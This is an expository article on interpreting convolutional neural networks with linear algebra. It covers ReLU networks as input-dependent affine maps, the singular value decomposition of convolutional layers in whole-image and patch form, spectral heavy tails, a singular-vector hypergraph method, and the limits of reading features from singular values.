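# Explaining Convolutional Networks with Linear Algebra: Local Linear Maps, Singular Vectors and Their Limits

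## How a convolutional network becomes a matrix for one image

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes its input, usually an image, through a stack of layers and applies the same small sets of weights at every position. People use such networks to label photographs, remove noise from them and enlarge them. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks*, in Dive into Deep Learning, begins its history with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found in cats and monkeys that neurons early in the visual cortex respond to edges and bars in one small patch of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron (1980) arranged similar local detectors in layers, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and collaborators trained such a network end to end to read handwritten ZIP codes. In 2012 a much deeper network beat the best earlier methods on ImageNet, a large photo-classification challenge.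 Convolutional networks are still a mainstay of computer vision, alongside the newer vision transformers.

Training sets a convolutional network's weights automatically, and there can be millions of them. A person can read every weight and still not know why the network labelled a photograph "cougar".

Linear algebra is one way to explain a convolutional network. A linear map multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. Any such map can be written as a matrix, and mathematicians have long known how to break matrices into simpler parts. Nearly all the arithmetic in a convolutional network is linear, and the rest consists mostly of simple switches. Once the switches are set for a given image, the network multiplies that image by one matrix and adds a constant.

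### The parts of the network

A grey image is a grid of numbers. A colour image is three grids, one each for red, green and blue, and each grid is called a channel. A convolutional layer takes a filter, say a 3×3 square of weights, lays it over one corner of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. Then it moves the filter one step along and repeats. The finished grid is called a feature map. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative ones on its right produces large numbers wherever the image goes from bright to dark, left to right, so its feature map marks one kind of vertical edge.

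With several input channels, the filter has a separate square of weights for each, and the layer adds the results. With several filters, the layer produces several feature maps, which serve as the channels of the next layer. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) shows a layer that turns two maps into three. That layer has six 3×3 squares, or 54 weights, however large the image is. Most layers also add a constant, the bias, to every number in a feature map.

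Stacking such layers only produces another linear map, so designers put a nonlinear unit after each one. The usual choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, *z*), which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) made an early case for using it in deep networks. The paper also noted that a given input turns on only some of the units, and that the computation is linear on those.

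The remaining part is pooling, which shrinks a feature map by sliding a window over it and replacing each window with one number. Average pooling takes the mean, which is a linear operation. Max pooling acts as another switch, selecting the largest entry and discarding the others.

### Convolution as a matrix

A convolution can be written as a matrix if the image is first written row by row as one long list. Dumoulin and Visin do this for a 3×3 filter on a 4×4 image. The image becomes a list of 16 numbers. The filter fits in four places, so the output has four numbers and the layer is a matrix with four rows and 16 columns. Each row holds the same nine weights and seven zeros, so the matrix has 64 entries but only nine free weights. The weights sit further to the right in each successive row as the filter moves across the image.

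That repetition distinguishes a convolution from a general linear map. Gilbert Strang explains in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture that an *n* by *n* convolution matrix has at most *n* free parameters, while an unrestricted matrix has *n*². For layers with several channels, *Mad Max* (2018), a paper on the piecewise-linear structure of deep networks, builds one block of repeated weights for each pair of input and output channels and stacks the blocks into a single large matrix. Its blocks are circulant, meaning that a filter running off one edge of the image wraps around to the opposite edge. Many practical layers pad the border with zeros instead, which changes only the matrix entries that handle the border.

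A signal of three numbers is enough to see all of this at work. Let the layer compute each entry minus the next one, wrapping round at the end. Its filter has two weights, 1 and −1, and its matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\0&1&-1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the signal *x* = (3, 1, 2), the layer gives 3 − 1 = 2, 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 − 3 = −1. A ReLU then turns (2, −1, −1) into (2, 0, 0), and the last layer adds these three numbers, so the output is 2.

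### ReLU as a mask

For this one signal, a matrix could have done the ReLUs' job. Multiplying (2, −1, −1) by the diagonal matrix *D* with entries 1, 0, 0 also gives (2, 0, 0). The final sum is a row of ones. The whole network, on this input, is therefore the product

$$(1\;\;1\;\;1)\,D\,C=(1\;\;{-1}\;\;0),$$

and this effective row times the signal gives 3 − 1 + 0 = 2, which is the right answer.

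Changing the last entry from 2 to 0.5 makes the differences 2, 0.5 and −2.5. The second unit is now on, so *D* has the entries 1, 1, 0, and the effective row is the sum of the first two rows of *C*, (1, 0, −1). The output is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The weights are the same in both runs, and the network is nonlinear only because *D* depends on the input.

The same bookkeeping works at any depth. Take a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$, additive constants $b_1,\dots,b_L$, and a ReLU after every layer but the last. For an input $x$, let $D_l$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, multiply everything out and arrive at

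$$f(x)=A_x x+b_x,\qquad A_x=W_L D_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots D_1W_1,$$

$$b_x=b_L+\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}W_LD_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots W_{l+1}D_l\,b_l .$$

From right to left, the factors of $A_x$ apply the first layer, mask its output, apply the second layer, mask that output, and so on up to the network's final output. $A_x$ is the frozen linear map of the network at $x$. It has the subscript $x$ because the matrix may differ from one image to another.

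In the formula for $b_x$, each layer's constants pass through that layer's mask and then through all the masked layers above it. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the total the net bias. If each unit in the small network has a constant of −1, the three units receive 1, −2 and −2 on the input (3, 1, 2), and the output is 1. The effective row is still (1, −1, 0) and contributes 2. The net bias is −1 because only the first unit is on, so only its constant reaches the output.

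If a network has no additive constants, the net bias $b_x$ is zero for every input and the output is exactly $A_x x$. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this for ReLU networks. For networks that do have constants, it also shows how to divide the net bias exactly among them, which identifies the units that supplied it. The net bias is still separate from the matrix, so an analysis of $A_x$ alone will miss the contribution of $b_x$ to the output.

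Convolutional layers are already matrices, so they need no special treatment. Hein and colleagues also include skip connections, which carry a layer's values past the layers that follow, and both average and max pooling. Max pooling becomes a matrix of ones and zeros that selects the largest value in each window. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's value using averages over many images, breaks the exact formula during training but not afterwards, when the averages are fixed. Ye (2025), in *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks Through a Linear Lens*, lists it among the components that break the formula, while Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, counts the stored averages as ordinary weights. Layer normalisation, which recomputes its averages for every input, and smooth units such as GELU break the formula even in a trained network, so researchers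 must freeze or otherwise approximate them.

### Where the matrix holds

The activation pattern is the list of which units are on and off. Two inputs with the same pattern have the same masks, and therefore the same $A_x$ and $b_x$. A linear region is the set of all inputs that share a given pattern.

In the small network without the constants, the pattern "on, off, off" requires the first entry to be larger than the second, the second to be no larger than the third, and the third to be no larger than the first. So the row (1, −1, 0) is valid for exactly the signals where the first entry is the largest and the third lies between the other two. If the first two entries are 3 and 1, the output is 2 for any third entry from 1 to 3. A third entry of 0.5 puts the signal in another region.

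Each of those conditions divides space in two with a flat boundary, whatever the network's depth. Hein and colleagues write a linear region as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. The region is therefore a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents, as *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) also explains. So if two images lie in the same region, every blend between them does too. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example small enough to draw, a network for a modified version of the logical function XOR. It divides the plane into three regions, with one affine map (a matrix plus a constant) on each. A full-sized network has a vast number of regions.

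Inside a region, $A_x$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For most functions, the Jacobian gives only an approximation, which gets worse farther from the point. For a ReLU network, it is exact throughout the region but can fail outside it. The derivative may not exist on a boundary between regions, but boundaries are infinitely thin, so almost no input lands on one. $A_x$ is convenient to compute because the software that trains networks already computes derivatives.

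### Reading the matrix

Each row of $A_x$ belongs to one output and has one weight for every input pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. In a classifier, each pixel's value times its weight in the "cougar" row is the amount that pixel adds to or subtracts from the cougar score. A denoiser estimates a clean image from a noisy one, so each output is a pixel, and its row holds the weights for computing that pixel as a weighted sum of the noisy pixels. Mohan and colleagues call these rows adaptive filters because the weights change with the input image.

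A column belongs to one input pixel and shows which outputs that pixel feeds. Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, speak of receptive filters for rows and projective filters for columns. (They also call the net bias the "residual".)

Rows and columns come one at a time, and there are a lot of them. A denoiser working on a patch of 40 by 40 pixels has a matrix with 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns, or 2.56 million entries. The singular value decomposition (SVD) summarises the matrix as a whole. It factors any matrix as $A=USV^{T}$, and for a network at $x$ this gives

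$$f(x)=\sum_i s_i\,(v_i^{T}x)\,u_i+b_x .$$

The input directions $v_i$ are all at right angles to one another, as are the output directions $u_i$. The singular values $s_i$ are gains and are never negative. For each $i$, the frozen map computes how much of $v_i$ the input contains, multiplies that amount by $s_i$, and outputs $u_i$ scaled by the result. For image networks, both $v_i$ and $u_i$ can be images. If a singular value is near zero, the map discards almost all of the matching input pattern. The list of singular values, called the spectrum, shows how many patterns get through.

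Without its final sum, the small network has the frozen map *DC*. For the signal (3, 1, 2), the only non-zero row of *DC* is the first, (1, −1, 0). The map therefore has one non-zero singular value, √2, with input direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 and output direction (1, 0, 0). The signal's component along the input direction is √2. Multiplying this by the singular value gives 2, so the output is (2, 0, 0), as before.

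When singular vectors are shown as pictures, a pattern with a large singular value may be almost absent from the image, because the value measures how much the map would amplify the pattern if it were present. The vectors can also be chosen in more than one way. Flipping the sign of both vectors in a pair leaves the map unchanged, and when several singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors among themselves is equally valid. The matrix *C* above has singular values √3, √3 and 0, so its first two input patterns are an arbitrary choice.

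An eigenvector of a matrix $A$ is a pattern $v$ that the matrix only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$ called the eigenvalue, so $Av=\lambda v$. Eigenvectors are defined only when the output has the same size as the input, as it does in a denoiser but not in a classifier. Even then, the eigendecomposition usually differs from the singular value decomposition. For example, the map *DC* sends (1, 0, 0) to itself, so it has an eigenvalue of 1, but its largest singular value is √2 and belongs to a different input pattern. *C* has complex eigenvalues, about 1.5 ± 0.87*i*, which have no real eigenvectors to display.

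The eigendecomposition and the SVD coincide when the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. A matrix is symmetric when input pixel *j* affects output pixel *i* exactly as much as input pixel *i* affects output pixel *j*. When both conditions hold, the input and output directions can be the same patterns, and the singular values are the eigenvalues. If a symmetric matrix has a negative eigenvalue, the two decompositions differ only in where the sign appears. An eigenvalue of −2 becomes a gain of 2 in the SVD, and the output pattern is the negative of the input pattern. We can only find out how close a trained network's matrix is to symmetric by measuring it.

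### Describing, predicting and explaining

Whether an exact matrix explains the network depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation might do at least three things: describe one response, predict how the network responds to altered inputs, or show what algorithm the network uses.

Description is the easiest to get. In the small network, the three entries of (3, 1, 2) contribute 3, −1 and 0, which add up to exactly the output, 2. Armenta does the same for ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet-152, multiplying each column of the Jacobian by its pixel and adding the net bias as a last column. Each row of the resulting table then sums exactly to the score of its class. The architecture guarantees these exact sums, even in a ReLU network with random weights, so they are not evidence that we have understood anything. A discovery would have to come from what the rows or singular vectors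 look like.

Using the effective row to predict how the output will change is riskier. The third entry of (3, 1, 2) has zero weight in that row and contributes nothing, but lowering it to 0.5 raises the output to 2.5, whereas the frozen row predicts 2. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this kind of failure as well understood for gradients, which are reliable for very small changes but may mislead about larger ones. Their own theorem is about methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which compare an input with a baseline and divide the difference in output among the input's features. They prove that, for reasonably rich classes of model, two models can have identical attributions at an input and behave in arbitrarily different ways close by, so a user can't in general beat random guessing about what a change would do. They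 attribute this partly to the requirement that the contributions sum to something meaningful, which has little to do with what happens when a feature changes. The theorem doesn't cover the frozen map directly, but it is a good reason not to assume that contributions that add up to the output also predict how it will change.

They suggest running the model on many altered inputs and observing how it responds. We can test a linear analysis the same way, by changing the image along a direction taken from the matrix and checking whether the network responds as the matrix predicts. Armenta tried a similar test on three pretrained ImageNet networks, using directions from the matrix to construct counterfactuals, which are altered inputs meant to change the network's answer, but none of the 54 attempts worked.

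Explaining the algorithm requires still more. For every input, the small network computes the largest entry minus the smallest, because the downward steps on a ring of three numbers always add up to that difference. The row (1, −1, 0) gives the first entry minus the second, which is the same calculation when the first entry is the largest and the second is the smallest. There are six such rows, one for each choice of largest and smallest entry. Someone who had seen only one of them could describe one response exactly but would not know the general rule.

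Even all six rows wouldn't show which algorithm the network uses. A different network could find the largest entry by comparing the numbers in turn, find the smallest in the same way, and subtract. Its intermediate values would be different, but its effective row at (3, 1, 2) would still be (1, −1, 0). Armenta proves more generally that two ReLU networks that compute the same function around an input have the same matrix and net bias there, whatever their architectures, provided that no unit in either network is exactly at its switching point. Armenta presents this as an advantage, since the matrix doesn't depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the neurons. It is also a limitation for anyone who wants to know the algorithm, because $A_x$ alone doesn't show which of two procedures with the same results the network uses.

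Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this gap with two terms. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a range of inputs. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. A neural network's matrix multiplications belong to the implementation, about which researchers already know essentially everything. They also expect a good explanation to compress many observations into something shorter. By that measure, a matrix of 2.56 million numbers for a single 40-by-40 patch, with a new matrix for the next region, is a poor explanation unless it turns out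 to have a simple structure.

To learn what algorithm a network uses, an analyst can keep the factors of $A_x$ separate, so that the layers stay visible, or compare the matrices of many inputs. Ye compared the matrices for 1,000 handwritten digits in a small network without additive constants. Before training, the matrices for 4s, 7s and 9s were mixed together; afterwards, each digit mostly had its own cluster. The 1s stayed in several sub-clusters, which Ye attributes to different ways of writing the digit, with and without a bar at the foot. This suggests that the network applies similar maps to similar inputs. But the network was fully connected, not convolutional, and the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of very high-dimensional matrices, which can show that they fall into groups but not what the maps in a group have in common.

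## The singular vectors of a single convolutional layer

The frozen linear map of a whole network changes from image to image, but a single convolutional layer has fixed weights, so analyzing the network layer by layer requires decomposing only one matrix per layer. However, this matrix doesn't account for the ReLU after the layer or for which inputs the layer receives.

The layer can also be written as either of two matrices, one that acts on the whole image and one that acts on a small patch of it. Both hold the same weights and produce the same feature maps, but they have different singular values and vectors.

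### The matrix that acts on the whole image

The large matrix acts on the image written as one long list. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) presents a fast way to compute the matrix's singular values for use in training. These values limit how much the layer can stretch or shrink signals passing through it in either direction. If they are all close to 1, the error signals sent backwards during training neither explode nor die out.

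Decomposing the full matrix directly is impractical for layers of ordinary size. A layer with *c* input and *c* output channels on an *n* × *n* feature map has an *n*²*c* × *n*²*c* matrix, and the work of decomposing it grows as *n*⁶*c*³. When van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025) tried this with 16 channels in *LFA applied to CNNs*, a map 32 pixels wide took over 400 seconds. A map 64 pixels wide gave a matrix with 65,536 rows, and with larger maps they ran into memory limits.

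The shortcut relies on waves. Take a signal $x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}$ with one channel and a filter with weights $w_0,\dots,w_{k-1}$ that wraps around at the end. The output at position $j$ is

$$y_j=\sum_p w_p\,x_{j+p}.$$

Now let the signal be a wave, $x_j=\omega^{fj}$, where $\omega=e^{2\pi i/n}$ and the whole number $f$ is the frequency, meaning how many cycles fit into the signal. Then

$$y_j=\sum_p w_p\,\omega^{f(j+p)}=\Big(\sum_p w_p\,\omega^{fp}\Big)\,\omega^{fj}.$$

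The output is the same wave, multiplied by the number in brackets. So each wave is an eigenvector of the large matrix, and its eigenvalue is the Fourier transform of the filter at that frequency. There are *n* of these waves, all at right angles to one another, so any signal can be written as a weighted sum of them. When a matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles, its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues.

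The same argument works for an image, using waves with two frequencies, *u* down the image and *v* across it. With several channels, each pair of an input channel and an output channel has its own square of weights, and so its own number at each frequency. Sedghi and colleagues collect the numbers for one frequency in a *c*×*c* matrix, $P^{(u,v)}$. If the input is a wave of that frequency, with some strength in each channel, the output is a wave of the same frequency, and $P^{(u,v)}$ converts the input strengths into output strengths. Because waves of different frequencies never mix, the large matrix splits into *n*² small ones, and its singular values are those of all the small ones together. For a 64×64 map with 16 channels, 4,096 matrices of 16 by 16 replace a single matrix with 65,536 rows.

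The method computes *c*² fast Fourier transforms, which take about *n*² log *n* steps each, and then *n*² SVDs, which take about *c*³ steps each. The total running time is *O*(*n*²*c*²(*c* + log *n*)), and the method can be written in two lines of Python.

Van Betteray and colleagues eliminated the logarithm by using local Fourier analysis, a method from the study of numerical solvers for differential equations. It adds up the sum in brackets directly at each frequency. A 3×3 filter has only nine terms for each pair of channels, however large the image, so the method takes *O*(*n*²*c*³) operations. The speedup is modest because both methods must then decompose the same small matrices, which takes most of the time. With 16 channels, local Fourier analysis was 1.09 times as fast on a map 256 pixels wide. On a map 16,384 pixels wide, with 4.29 billion singular values, it was 1.44 times as fast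 and took 125 minutes. Most of the time saved on the larger map came from a better arrangement of the numbers in memory, which sped up the SVDs.

Both methods assume that the image wraps around, whereas most layers pad the border with zeros. Yi (2020), in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers*, proved that the average error this causes in the singular values shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*. Van Betteray and colleagues also found that the border clearly mattered on a map 4 pixels wide but hardly at all on one 32 pixels wide. The approximation is therefore likely to be poorest in a classifier's last layers, where the maps are smallest.

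The derivation implies that the singular vectors of the large matrix are waves that fill the whole image, each with a mix of channels attached. In a layer with one channel in and one out, the waves are the same for every filter, trained or random. Training changes only the gains and the channel mixes, so a picture of one of these vectors would show stripes whatever the layer had learned to detect. This makes the vectors awkward to use for explaining a network. The gains do not single out a handful of important patterns either. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, Sedghi and colleagues found that most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more.

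### The matrix that acts on one patch

The second matrix is much smaller. A filter covers one patch at a time, so its weights fit in a single row with no added zeros or repeated weights. A layer with *d* filters, each *k*×*k* pixels over *c* channels, becomes a matrix with *d* rows and *ck*² columns. To run the layer, we write each overlapping patch of the image as a column and multiply the matrix by these columns.

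*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) penalises the largest singular value of this small matrix during training to make networks less sensitive to changes in their input. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) bases an interpretation method on the same matrix. The matrix's input singular vectors are patches, and its output singular vectors are lists of *d* numbers, one for each output channel. In the second layer of VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the small matrix has 64 singular values and the large one has 3.21 million.

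The two matrices have different singular values even for a tiny filter. For the filter (1, −1) on a ring of three numbers, the large matrix is the *C* of the earlier example, with singular values 0, √3 and √3. The Fourier method gives the same three values, as the absolute values of $1-\omega^f$ for *f* = 0, 1 and 2, with $\omega=e^{2\pi i/3}$. The small matrix is the single row (1, −1), whose only singular value is √(1² + 1²) = √2.

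The difference comes from the overlap between patches, which the small matrix leaves out because it covers only one position. The signal (1, −1, 0) has length √2. Its first patch, (1, −1), matches the filter and produces 2, a gain of 2/√2 = √2, which is the gain of the small matrix. But the two nonzero numbers also appear in the neighbouring patches, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which each produce −1. The full output is (2, −1, −1), which has length √6, so the gain of the large matrix is √6/√2 = √3. Because of the overlap, the top singular value of the large matrix also depends on the number of entries in the signal. On a ring of four, the layer doubles the signal (1, −1, 1, −1), so the top singular value rises to 2, while that of the small matrix stays at √2.

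The same reasoning bounds the large matrix's top singular value from both sides. It is at least as large as the small matrix's, because an image can be blank except for the patch that the small matrix amplifies most. It is at most *k* times the small matrix's, because each pixel lies in at most *k*² patches. Van Betteray and colleagues describe the small matrix's top singular value as a loose upper bound on the large matrix's, but in the example it is too low, at √2 compared with √3. Multiplying it by √2 in the example, or by *k* for a *k*×*k* filter, gives a valid upper bound.

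The choice between the large matrix and the small one hardly seems to matter for controlling training. Sedghi and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and every 100 steps cut down any singular value above a limit. Test error fell from 6.2% to 5.3% with the large matrix, and the small matrix reached the same best accuracy with its own limit. The choice matters a great deal for interpretation, because it determines whether the singular vectors are image-wide waves or patches.

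### Heavy tails and the case for the small matrix

Praggastis and colleagues prefer the small matrix partly because its rows are easy to compare. Multiplying it by its own transpose gives a *d*×*d* table of how much each pair of filters overlaps. The large matrix repeats every filter at every position, so its table also includes overlaps between filters at different positions, and it is unclear how those relate to what the layer does.

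They also appeal to the spectrum. If the entries of a large matrix are random, its singular values follow a known curve, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which stops at a definite maximum. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found that modern trained networks have a long tail of larger values instead, and they fitted the tail with a power law. The heavier the tail, the smaller the exponent, α. They then built a score for the whole network,

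$$\hat\alpha=\sum_l \alpha_l\,\log\lambda_l^{\max},$$

where $\lambda_l^{\max}$ is the square of the largest singular value in layer *l*. Lower scores went with better test accuracy, so the weights alone gave a forecast of how well the network would do on images it had never met.

Martin and Mahoney's theory concerned fully connected layers, where every input has a separate weight to every output, and they had no settled way to turn a convolutional layer into a matrix. Praggastis and colleagues compared the alternatives on three families of ImageNet classifiers. The score from the small matrix predicted test accuracy considerably better than the score from the large matrix, and also better than the score from the single-channel squares of weights that Martin and Mahoney had used.

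Their figures for VGG-16 are less clear-cut. In the first layer the small matrix has a heavy tail and the large one doesn't, and in the second the small matrix has an exponent of 1.66 and the large one 4.63. From the seventh layer on the order reverses, and in the thirteenth the small matrix has an exponent of 4.02 and the large one 1.75. The large matrix has the heavier tail in seven of the twelve layers they tabulate. If heavy tails are a sign of learned structure, the small matrix shows more of it than the large one only in the early layers.

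Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, dispute the power law itself. They estimated the exponent at successive points along the tail. A true power law would give a constant estimate, but for most of the networks they studied the estimate varied. The score may still predict accuracy, but that would be evidence about how well the training went, and a well-trained network's singular vectors need not be recognisable features.

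### From patches to classes

The team behind the method, most of it at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, spent the first year of the wider project building graphs of the units and channels that contributed most to each decision (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *DeepDataProfiler*). The graphs separated the classes well but didn't explain the decisions. That made the team wonder whether channels were the right parts to study, and in the second year they switched to singular vectors.

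The new method starts from a quantity they call the signal. For a patch *p* and a singular vector $v_i$ with singular value $s_i$, the signal is

$$s_i\,(v_i^{T}p),$$

the amount of the pattern in the patch times the gain. Averaging over all the patches of an image leaves one number per singular vector, so each image has a short list of signals at each layer. Praggastis and colleagues acknowledge that the average is coarse. A strong match in one corner and a weak match everywhere can come out the same.

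Two thresholds then link the singular vectors to the classes. A vector is significant for an image if its average signal is above a cut-off, usually a high percentile of all the signals in that layer. It is significant for a class if it is significant for most of the class's images (at least 75% in most of the examples). The result is a hypergraph, a graph in which an edge can join any number of points. The points are singular vectors, and each class is an edge joining all the vectors significant for it.

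Vectors that belong to exactly the same classes form a group. A group ranks above another in a hierarchy if its classes include all of the other's and more, so general patterns are at the top and specialised ones at the bottom. To see what a group responds to, the researchers compute an artificial image that maximises its signal and find the real images that produce the strongest signals. They warn that an artificial image can spread a pattern across the whole picture when real images contain it in one place.

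Praggastis and colleagues use a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as their example. It has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The first layer has 32 filters of 3×3 on a single grey channel, so its small matrix is 32 by 9 and has nine input patterns. In the second layer, using 50 test images per digit and a cut-off at the 85th percentile, they found ten singular vectors that were significant for at least one digit. These vectors formed four groups. The top group was significant for all ten digits. Further down, a group of two vectors responded to large black areas, and one of them responded most where the black lay just to the left of white. Another group, with only one vector, responded to patches with more white and narrow bands of black at the edges. They suggest that this branch separates images partly by how much of each is background.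 In the first fully connected layer, the two largest singular values corresponded to recognisable shapes, including an S-curve and a figure eight.

The examples from larger networks are less substantial. In the seventh convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the artificial images for groups linked to living things had softer edges than those for groups linked to vehicles. In the eleventh layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, two photographs of dogs shared a significant singular vector, and an overlay showed which parts of each photograph resembled its artificial image.

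In a more interesting case from nuclear forensics, the project team applied the method to a ResNet-34 that classifies electron-microscope images of uranium compounds by the chemical process that made them. One singular vector in a late layer picked out one of the routes to uranium dioxide, and its positive signals came from the empty space in the images. Forensic researchers had already suspected that cue. The team adds that material collected in the field will probably be more dispersed, which would make the cue fail. An explanation ought to catch this kind of problem before anyone relies on the classifier. But the team presents the result as exploratory and doesn't report removing the vector to see whether the classifications changed.

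Praggastis and colleagues count only positive signals because they found those the most informative, but this choice looks hard to defend. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and flipping it turns every positive signal for that vector into a negative one. The sign the software returns can therefore affect whether a vector appears in the hypergraph.

### Do large singular values mark the features that matter?

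The method rests on the claim that a classifier uses the features that match the singular vectors with the largest singular values. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, tested part of this claim directly. They set singular values in a layer of a trained network to zero, starting from the smallest, and measured the accuracy as they went. In the second convolutional layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the training accuracy held up until they had removed about 90% of the values. Fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG19, two large ImageNet classifiers, also kept their test accuracy as long as the largest values remained.

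This is better evidence than the shape of a spectrum, since it comes from running the network on real images with its ReLUs in place. It shows that about a tenth of the directions are together enough for that layer. It doesn't show that the higher-ranked directions within that tenth matter more, or that any one direction corresponds to a feature. The evidence for convolutional layers also comes from a single small network, because the researchers cut only fully connected layers in the ImageNet classifiers.

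Singular vectors with small singular values can also hold learned information. When Staats and colleagues shuffled all the training labels, so that the network could only memorise them, training accuracy dropped sharply once they had removed more than 30% of the singular values. The memorised labels were mostly stored in singular vectors from the middle of the spectrum, which passed statistical tests for randomness. Thamm and colleagues make the point more generally with a thought experiment in which one network learns to copy another whose weights are random. A perfect copy would have learned everything there was to learn, but its weights would still look random.

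A direction with a low singular value can even carry the distinction that matters most. For example, if a layer has two similar filters, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the SVD returns the direction of their sum, which captures what they have in common, with a gain of √1.8 ≈ 1.34. It also returns the direction of their difference, which separates them, with a gain of only √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Singular vectors must be at right angles to one another, but useful features often aren't, so neither direction matches one of the filters.

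The MNIST network may be an example of this. In its second layer, the vector with the largest gain was one of those significant for every digit. Praggastis and colleagues discuss three vectors as separating images, and two of these had gains of only about 0.9, ranking fifteenth and sixteenth.

A layer's SVD is also computed without the data, so a pattern with a large gain may hardly ever occur in the images. The signal corrects for this by multiplying the gain by the pattern's actual strength, so it is a better guide than the singular value alone. Other researchers go further and use averages over the data to explain the covariances of the weights.

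A deeper problem with reading importance from the gains is that two networks can compute exactly the same function with different gains. If we multiply one filter and its bias by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for that channel by 10, every output of the network stays the same, because a ReLU gives ten times the output for ten times the input. Yet the first layer's top singular value may now be up to ten times larger, and its top singular vector will have turned towards the enlarged filter. Batch normalisation adds a further complication. As Sedghi and colleagues note, it makes a network less sensitive to layers with large gains, and then applies adjustable scales of its own. The scales that training produces aren't random, so the singular values of a trained network may well be informative, but we can't tell from their size alone what the network relies on.

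### What survives the ReLU

A ReLU acts on each channel separately, regardless of the layer's singular directions. Consider a layer with two output channels and an output singular vector (1, −1)/√2. A patch that matches the corresponding input pattern might produce (1, −1). The ReLU turns this into (1, 0), which is half of (1, −1) plus half of (1, 1), so the output now has a component along (1, 1) that was absent before the ReLU. A patch with the opposite pattern produces (−1, 1), which the ReLU turns into (0, 1), so the two signs of one singular direction end up in separate channels.

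The ReLU gives researchers a reason to prefer the channels to other sets of directions. They would have none if the network were purely linear. Praggastis and colleagues themselves cite work by David Bau and colleagues, who found that directions close to the channels were more meaningful than random rotations of them. But a single channel can also respond to unrelated concepts. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) show a channel in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 that responds strongly to parts of both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They split it in two by rearranging the weights, using the fact that the two concepts produced different patterns of activity in the previous layer. Others avoid the mismatch between linear analysis and the ReLU by replacing the ReLU, for example with bilinear layers, whose algebra is exact.

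Praggastis and colleagues answer the ReLU objection with a result from Dittmer, King and Maass (2018), in *Singular Values for ReLU Layers*. By their account, it shows that only inputs strongly aligned with the top singular vectors persist through a ReLU. The original paper proves something narrower. It writes a layer without constants as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)=D_x\,U S V^{T}x,$$

where $D_x$ is the mask of ones and zeros for the input *x*. The size of the output then depends on how well *x* matches each input singular vector, and on how much of the result the mask removes. Dittmer and colleagues define the "ReLU singular values" of the layer as

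$$s_k=\min_{\operatorname{rank}L\le k}\;\max_{\|x\|\le 1}\;\big\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)-\mathrm{ReLU}(Lx)\big\| .$$

$s_k$ is the worst error that remains after replacing *A* with the best possible matrix of rank *k*. Without the ReLUs, the same formula gives the ordinary singular values, counted from zero. A ReLU never moves two points further apart, so $s_k$ can't be larger than the corresponding ordinary singular value. For random 4×4 matrices, the estimates of $s_k$ were often much smaller than the ordinary values.

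This is a good reason to discard small singular values, because a substitute that works well before the ReLU works at least as well after it. But the ReLU can still block components with large singular values. In a layer with a single filter, for example, a patch that is the exact negative of the filter aligns as strongly as possible with the only singular vector, yet the ReLU sets the result to zero. Dittmer and colleagues allow for this in their hypothesis that misclassified inputs tend to lack matches with high-gain singular vectors that the ReLU doesn't block.

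Their pruning experiment is stronger support. They removed singular values one at a time, always from the layer where removal did the least harm, and retrained the network along the way. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units, which scored about 52% on CIFAR-10, stayed at around 50% until the three layers had ranks of 18, 8 and 6. At that point it had 61,206 parameters, compared with 328,510 for an ordinary network of the same width. So a few directions per layer can be enough to preserve most of the accuracy, even with ReLUs between layers, at least after retraining.

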